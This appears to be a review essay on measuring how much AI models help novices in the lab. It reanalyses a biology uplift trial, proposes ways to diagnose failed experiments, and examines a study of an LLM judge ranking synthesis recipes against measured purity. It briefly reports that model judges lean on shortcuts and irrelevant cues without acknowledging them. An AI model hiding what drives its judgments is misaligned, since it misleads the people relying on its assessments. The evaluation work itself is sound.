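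The new count also covers only the group with models, so it can't by itself explain why that group did no better at cloning than the internet group, where 14 of 76 people succeeded. Wrong advice would explain the lack of a difference if the internet group chose its materials about as well as the group with models did. Hong and colleagues have some evidence that it did, because both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. But that comparison relies on the same requests that proved misleading.

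Some of the remaining 17 failures may have had causes other than poor bench work. A protocol can have the right materials and method but give a wrong time or temperature in a later step. The standard for success was also strict, requiring two finished products with no errors that counted. Of the 77 people with models, 22 reached the milestone, which required one product and allowed a few errors. If all 22 were among the 29 with a workable plan, 76% of that group made something usable. Estimates of how often novices can do the bench work therefore range from 21% to 76%, depending on whom one counts and how one defines success.

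### Newer models and poorly worded questions

Rodriguez and colleagues also examined how 2026 models perform on the problems that the earlier ones failed to solve. The newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most in the trial, and they handle poorly worded questions much better.

The improvement with poor questions matters especially for scoring because benchmark questions usually come from experts who know which details to include. Hong and colleagues note that a novice may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. For the frozen stock of *E. coli*, an expert might ask how much 80% glycerol to add to 0.5 mL of culture for a final concentration of 20%. A beginner might ask only how to freeze bacteria, without mentioning that their glycerol is 80%. A model could answer the expert correctly and still give the beginner volumes meant for 50% glycerol. Scoring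 a model on both versions would measure how much its answers depend on the person asking.

Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials with better models could find a larger benefit. This is plausible, at least for cloning, where so many participants never had a workable plan. But the prediction is about how people perform at the bench, so better answers to old questions can't confirm it. In a real conversation, a better first answer would also change what the participant asks next.

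### The case for hands-on skill

Skill remains a barrier in the reanalysis, since more than half of the 29 people whose materials and method could have worked still failed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never worked in a wet laboratory, states that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people. The pipetting results in the Active Site trial give this view some support. So few people met the pipetting standard at first that on the second day the team introduced an easier standard for moving on to the next tasks.

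About four in five participants eventually met the full pipetting standard, however. Among those who succeeded, the median number of attempts was five with models and eight without. In the internet group, 55% also succeeded at cell culture, a high rate for people who taught themselves techniques that scientists traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues call this rate much higher than anticipated, which is odd because they had planned for 53%.

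Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. These estimates rest on their own laboratory experience, and Mak also worked on the reanalysis, so the two SecureBio pieces are not independent. But the distinction helps in interpreting a failed experiment, because a novice who pipettes badly may only need another week, while one who can't tell why the experiment failed may repeat the same mistake for all eight weeks.

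### Four causes of the same empty plate

Suppose a beginner freezes *E. coli* using a model's protocol, thaws the tube a month later and finds that nothing grows on the plate. This failure has at least four possible causes, and the plate looks the same in every case.

| Cause | Example | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions | The protocol says to store the tube at 80 °C | The exact text the beginner used |
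| Instructions not followed | The protocol says −80 °C, but the beginner uses a refrigerator | A log of what the beginner did |
| Poor technique | The beginner leaves the thick glycerol unmixed at the bottom of the tube | Video, or an expert's attempt with the same text |
| Faulty materials or equipment | The freezer breaks down over a weekend | Temperature log and control tubes |

The log has to include the whole conversation, because without the beginner's question, a grader can't tell whether the model made a mistake or lacked a detail that only the beginner knew. A good log also marks which instructions the beginner chose, since a beginner may receive conflicting answers from two models and then follow a website.

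The log should record the beginner's actions as they happen. The original coding of the cloning task went wrong because it relied on a request, which is only a sign of what somebody may do later. A short form listing the materials going into the tube, filled in just before the experiment starts, would have prevented the confusion. It would also have greatly reduced the reading, since METR's post describes how hard it was to work through hundreds of pages of the trial's records.

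Intermediate checks narrow down when the failure happened. If the beginner spreads a little of the overnight culture on a plate before adding glycerol and colonies appear, the cells were alive then and something went wrong later. A second sample taken after an hour in the freezer would help show whether the problem was the freezing or the storage. Hong and colleagues tracked steps in a similar way, but a poorly defined check can mislead, as the 56 supposedly correct requests show.

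An expert should then repeat the work with the same materials, once from the model's text and once from a trusted reference protocol. The expert has to follow both texts literally, without silently correcting mistakes.

| Expert with the model's text | Expert with the reference | Most likely cause of the beginner's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Materials or equipment |
| Fails | Works | Wrong instructions |
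| Works | Works | Instructions not followed, or poor technique |

In the last case, the log can show whether the beginner departed from the text. If the beginner followed it, technique is the likely explanation, although the text may also have left out something that an expert does without thinking. For example, the instruction "mix" is enough for a microbiologist, but a beginner may need to be told that glycerol sinks to the bottom unless it is mixed in thoroughly.

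An expert's attempt can reveal that a success threshold is too high, and the Active Site trial provides a small example. The limited supplies given to participants had made the original threshold for the production task unrealistic, so the team lowered it to a fifth of its value to match what its own staff could achieve. The team made this change after the study, but before anyone knew which group had done better. Under the old threshold, some novices would have failed because of the supplies.

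These records still don't show what would have happened to a person who started with the wrong materials, because the first mistake hides any later ones. A third randomly chosen group, given a protocol that experts had already tested with the same supplies, could have answered that question. Wrong instructions would rarely be the cause of failure in that group, so its success rate would measure how well novices work from good instructions. Comparing it with the group using models would show how many failures better advice could have prevented.

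## 240 solid-state syntheses: a model judge tested against measurements

A model judge can read a protocol in seconds, while a bench test may take months, so a judge that could predict laboratory results would be valuable. Most tests of judges, including AlchemyBench, can't show whether a judge predicts those results, because they compare its verdicts with people's. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues, 2026), from the Paris materials company Altrove, used measurements instead. The team made 240 samples, measured their purity and tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could identify which recipes had worked better.

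The judge picked the better of two recipes 72% of the time. The team then hid parts of the recipes and found that the judge relied mostly on furnace temperature.

### Thirty firings of eight materials

In solid-state synthesis, a chemist grinds powders together and heats them until they react to form a new crystal. The Altrove team chose eight oxides and made each one under the same 30 sets of conditions, which differed mainly in peak temperature, heating time, number of heating stages and atmosphere. For each oxide, the starting powders and their amounts stayed the same across all 30.

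The team measured the products by X-ray diffraction. Every crystalline material scatters X-rays in its own pattern, so software can use the combined pattern to estimate what share of a product's weight is the intended material. A specialist checked every result. Seven samples fused to their crucibles, evaporated or went missing, which left 233 purity values.

The many low and zero values are a strength of the data, because published recipes rarely report purity and almost never report failures, so they give little basis for comparing recipes. Three of the materials also had no published synthesis. The team has withheld the names of all the materials except a well-known lithium lanthanum zirconium oxide, so that later models can't learn the answers.

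The judge saw two recipes for the same material, presented with the same list of fields, and had to answer A or B. It judged each of the 3,170 pairs in both orders to cancel any position bias, making 6,340 comparisons. The pairs cover 229 of the 233 measured recipes, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other four. The team excluded 375 pairs from scoring because the two purities were identical and there was no right answer, which left 2,795.

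### From pairs to a ranking

A chemist deciding which recipe to try first needs a ranking, not thousands of separate verdicts. The usual tool for producing one is the Bradley–Terry model. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. The model gives each item a positive number called its strength:

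P(i beats j) = strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)

Suppose a judge compares three versions of the frozen stock protocol. Version A is correct, version B stores the tube at 80 °C, and version C freezes the cells before adding glycerol. The judge picks A over C in 20 of 30 comparisons, and C over B in 20 of 30. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for C and 1 for B fit these results exactly, because 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal two thirds. With these strengths, the model predicts that A would beat B in 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of comparisons, although the judge never compared those two versions.

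In practice, a program starts with the verdicts and searches for the strengths that make them most likely. It usually works with the logarithm of each strength, u:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

Only the difference between two values of u matters, so adding 10 to all of them would not change any comparison. A Bradley–Terry score can therefore show that one protocol is better than another, but not that either works. If a judge compared only versions B and C, one would rank first even though both would harm the cells.

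The model also assumes a single consistent order exists. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as a case where none does. A judge might prefer recipe A to recipe C for its step order, C to B for its temperature and B to A for its brevity, and no set of strengths could reproduce those preferences. In the Altrove study, the judge compared every pair equally often, so sorting by strength gives essentially the same order as counting wins. The model is more useful when there are too many recipes to compare every pair.

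### Where the judge was right

| Material | Published syntheses | Best purity | Accuracy | Choice flipped with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 41% | 0.62 | 14% |
| 2 | none | 27% | 0.45 | 9% |
| 3 | none | 96% | 0.71 | 10% |
| 4 | unclear | 92% | 0.73 | 18% |
| 5 | 1 to 3 | 100% | 0.75 | 6% |
| 6 | 1 to 3 | 92% | 0.86 | 5% |
| 7 | many | 95% | 0.66 | 7% |
| 8 | many | 83% | 0.85 | 1% |
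| All pairs | | | 0.72 | 9% |

X-ray diffraction can't reliably distinguish the well-known form of material 4 from an unreported one, so van Tilborg and colleagues leave the material out when they compare known materials with new ones.

For materials 3 to 8, the judge's accuracy rose steadily with the difference in purity between the two recipes, so most of its mistakes on those materials would have reduced the purity of a chemist's product only slightly. For material 1, accuracy stayed near 0.6 however large the difference was, and for material 2 it stayed near 0.5.

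The recorded answer may be wrong for some of the closest pairs. The purity values are uncertain by 1 to 2%, and the team made only one sample per recipe, so nobody knows how much the purity would vary if the firing were repeated. These uncertainties matter little when one recipe gives 90% and the other 10%, but the team scored every pair whose purities differed at all.

The figure of 0.72 also depends heavily on which materials the team chose. Materials 5, 6 and 8 alone would have given an average of 0.82, and materials 1 and 2 about 0.54. The 2,795 pairs come from only eight materials, and pairs from the same material share its chemistry, so the sample is effectively smaller than the number of pairs suggests.

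The judge was right on 78% of pairs from the four known materials and 62% of pairs from the three new ones. With so few materials, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). If not, the judge may have remembered published syntheses. Another possible explanation is that purity tended to rise with temperature in the known materials but showed no such overall trend in the new ones. If memory explained the gap, hiding the chemistry should have narrowed it, but the gap widened slightly, with accuracies of 75% and 53%.

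van Tilborg and colleagues suggest that flipped choices are a rough sign of uncertainty, since the judge flipped more often on materials where it was less accurate. The correlation they report, −0.79, matches the seven materials without material 4, which had the most flips and above-average accuracy. Including it weakens the correlation to about −0.62. A steady judge can also be wrong. On material 2, the judge made the same choice in both orders 91% of the time and did worse than a coin toss.

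### Hiding parts of the recipe

A masking test repeats the same comparisons with one kind of information removed. If accuracy hardly changes, the judge probably wasn't relying on that information. In one test, the team hid the material's formula and the names of its starting powders, so the judge knew how the chemist had processed the powders but not what they were. In others, the team hid all the temperatures or the atmosphere.

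The second column of the table shows the correlation between peak temperature and measured purity. A positive number means that hotter recipes tended to give purer products.

| Material | Heat and purity | Full recipe | No chemistry | No temperatures | No atmosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.55 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | +0.15 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 3 | +0.46 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
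| 4 | +0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 5 | +0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 6 | +0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 7 | +0.49 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 8 | +0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| All pairs, eight materials | | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Average of materials 3 to 8 | | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Hiding the chemistry reduced the judge's accuracy only slightly overall, while hiding the temperatures removed most of its advantage over guessing. The judge was more accurate on materials where heat helped more (rank correlation 0.91 across all eight). It picked the hotter recipe in 72% of the comparisons where the peak temperatures differed, and in 88% when the chemistry was hidden.

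The paper is inconsistent about which materials its figures cover. The abstract gives 0.68 and 0.56 as results for the six materials that respond well to heat, but they are the figures for all eight. For the six, the main text reports a drop in accuracy from 0.76 to 0.74 without the chemistry, which agrees with the table, while the conclusion reports a drop from 0.74 to 0.72. The main text also gives the loss from hiding temperatures as 0.137. That fits an average over the seven materials other than material 4, while the figures for all pairs give a loss of 0.16. The discrepancies don't affect the main finding, because temperature matters far more than chemistry in every version.

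Preferring the hotter recipe is a reasonable shortcut. It is often right, because solid powders usually need a lot of heat to react, and many chemists would start from the same assumption. But it fails when a case needs more knowledge. The purity of Material 1, for example, fell as the temperature rose, and without the chemistry the judge was right only 25% of the time, much worse than guessing.

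When the judge could see what material 1 was, its accuracy rose to 0.62, evidently because chemical knowledge partly overrode its bias toward hotter recipes. van Tilborg and colleagues conclude that chemistry only modulates the judge's choices. This is fair on average, but "hotter is better" mostly works for six of the eight materials, so an expert chemist might also lose little accuracy on those six from not knowing the material's name. Both recipes in a pair also used the same powders, so chemical knowledge could help only by indicating what kind of heating the material needed. A fairer test of that knowledge would include more materials like material 1, and pairs of recipes that start from different powders.

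Material 3 doesn't fit the main explanation either. The paper counts it among the materials dominated by heat, but hiding the temperatures didn't change the judge's accuracy. Hiding the atmosphere reduced accuracy from 0.71 to 0.42, so the judge was using the atmosphere instead.

Masking has to cover everything that reveals the hidden value. With the smaller model GPT-5.6 Luna, hiding only the peak temperature lowered accuracy from 0.73 to 0.64. Also hiding the "thermal budget", a field calculated from temperatures and times, lowered it to 0.58. Similarly, hiding the storage temperature in the frozen stock protocol would require removing "−80 °C freezer" from the equipment list. As a final check, the team hid every detail of the processing. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to 0.49 and its choices flipped 46% of the time, as expected from guessing.

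Accuracy alone would not have exposed the judge's shortcut of picking the hotter recipe. When the team tried fourteen prompts with GPT-5.6 Luna, accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.73, while the share of comparisons in which it picked the hotter recipe ranged from 65% to 95%. Asking the judge to explain its choices might not have helped much. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant cues to otherwise unchanged answers and found that model judges often relied on the cues without acknowledging them.

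A judge of biology protocols could rely on a similar shortcut, such as "colder is safer". It would reject version B of the frozen stock every time and appear expert, but it would also approve the faulty protocol that Li and colleagues made by changing an incubation from 37 °C to 4 °C. A test set in which every temperature error was a temperature set too high would never reveal the problem.

### A one-line rule as a rival

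The team already had all the purity values, so it could simulate the search for a good recipe. In each round, a method picked three recipes it had not yet tried, and the program revealed their purity. The judge still ranked recipes without seeing any results. The team compared it with a rule that tries the hottest recipes first, breaking ties by total furnace time, and with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the purity of untried recipes from the results so far.

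Ranking efficiency is 1 if a method tries the recipes from purest to least pure, about 0.5 if the order is random and 0 if it is exactly backwards. The early-success score gives most of its weight to finding good recipes at the very start.

| Method | Ranking efficiency | Early success | Efficiency on material 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Hottest first | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
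| Gaussian process | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Random order | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

Across the eight materials, the judge had no statistically significant advantage over the one-line rule for the whole search (p = 0.82), and the rule was better at finding good recipes early. The judge's clearest advantage was on material 1, where the rule did far worse than chance. On material 2, the judge's efficiency was only 0.41, below both the rule and random order. A chemist who already knows that a material needs heat can apply the rule without running a model, but one who doesn't know has some reason to use the judge.

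Before any measurements, the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.47 with the true order, while the Gaussian process had no data to learn from and did slightly worse than random. The Gaussian process matched the judge by the second round, and by the third it had found more of the three best recipes than the judge had. Ranking efficiency also puts the Gaussian process at a slight disadvantage, because it sometimes tries a doubtful recipe to learn from the result.

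The team then added some of the measured results to the judge's prompt. This raised the judge's average efficiency from 0.74 to 0.78 but barely changed its efficiency on material 1, the only material where heat clearly did harm.

Tests of protocol judges rarely include a baseline as simple as always choosing the longer protocol. If that baseline matched experts' preferences as often as a model judge did, there would be little reason to pay for the judge.

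GPT-5.6 Sol only ranked existing recipes, so its accuracy doesn't show how well it would write a new one. Length and confident wording might also influence its judgment of an ordinary written protocol, but they had little chance to do so here because the recipes shared a uniform layout.

### Other scores and their outcomes

No published study appears to have tested a score for biology protocols against bench results in this way. In *BioMARS 2.0*, experts confirmed scores for the system's 376 protocols, and its robots grew retinal organoids (small pieces of retina-like tissue) under 30 sets of conditions the system chose. But the team evaluated the two tasks separately, so the results can't show whether a protocol with a higher score grows better tissue.

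Closer evidence comes from computational biology, where a program can check the final answer. *scBench-Long* (2026) compared rubric scores with such checks for 1,068 attempts at analyzing single-cell data. Attempts that reached the right result had an average rubric score of 75.9%, against 58.7% for those that didn't. Attempts in the top tenth by rubric score passed the check about four times as often as attempts overall (44% against 11.7%), but 59 of those 106 attempts still failed.

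In chemistry, *RxnOptBench* (2026) is the nearest equivalent to the Altrove study. It uses 552 tables from papers published in 2025, each listing the sets of conditions that chemists tried for one reaction, and a model has to pick the set that gave the best result. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 36.8% correct against 17.8% for random choice. The outcomes are real measurements, but they are public, and chemists decide which of their attempts to publish. The benchmark compares answers with and without earlier results in the prompt, but it doesn't hide individual conditions to find out which ones a model relies on.

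Some studies use a weaker standard than a measured outcome. *Predicting Scale-Up Plausibility of Metal-Organic Framework Syntheses* (Walther, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to judge whether a recipe for a type of porous crystal would work at a scale of a gram or more. The model reached 93.5% accuracy, but its negative examples were recipes that experts considered unsuitable, not recipes that had failed when tried. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) lacked enough records of failed syntheses, so it compared models' predictions with calculated energies and found the predictions generally too optimistic.

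Even a laboratory test can pass a recipe that would fail as written. *Interpretable physics-informed retrieval-augmented generation language model for end-to-end inorganic crystal synthesis planning* (2026) reports trials of a model's plans for five materials. A plan counted as validated if the target crystal formed and the route, starting materials and main steps stayed the same, even if researchers had adjusted the heating temperatures and times. Such adjustments can determine whether a recipe works. In Altrove's experiments, the purity of material 5 ranged from 0 to 100% under different firing conditions with the same starting powders.

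Models seem to be poor at recognizing when they are likely to be wrong, so running bench tests only where the judge is unsure could miss errors. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models and experts to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14 to 26% of the time and the experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever their rating. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and predicting a result is harder than choosing between two recipes. Still, a laboratory that wanted to rely on a judge's confidence would first have to check it against experiments, including some where the judge's confidence was high.
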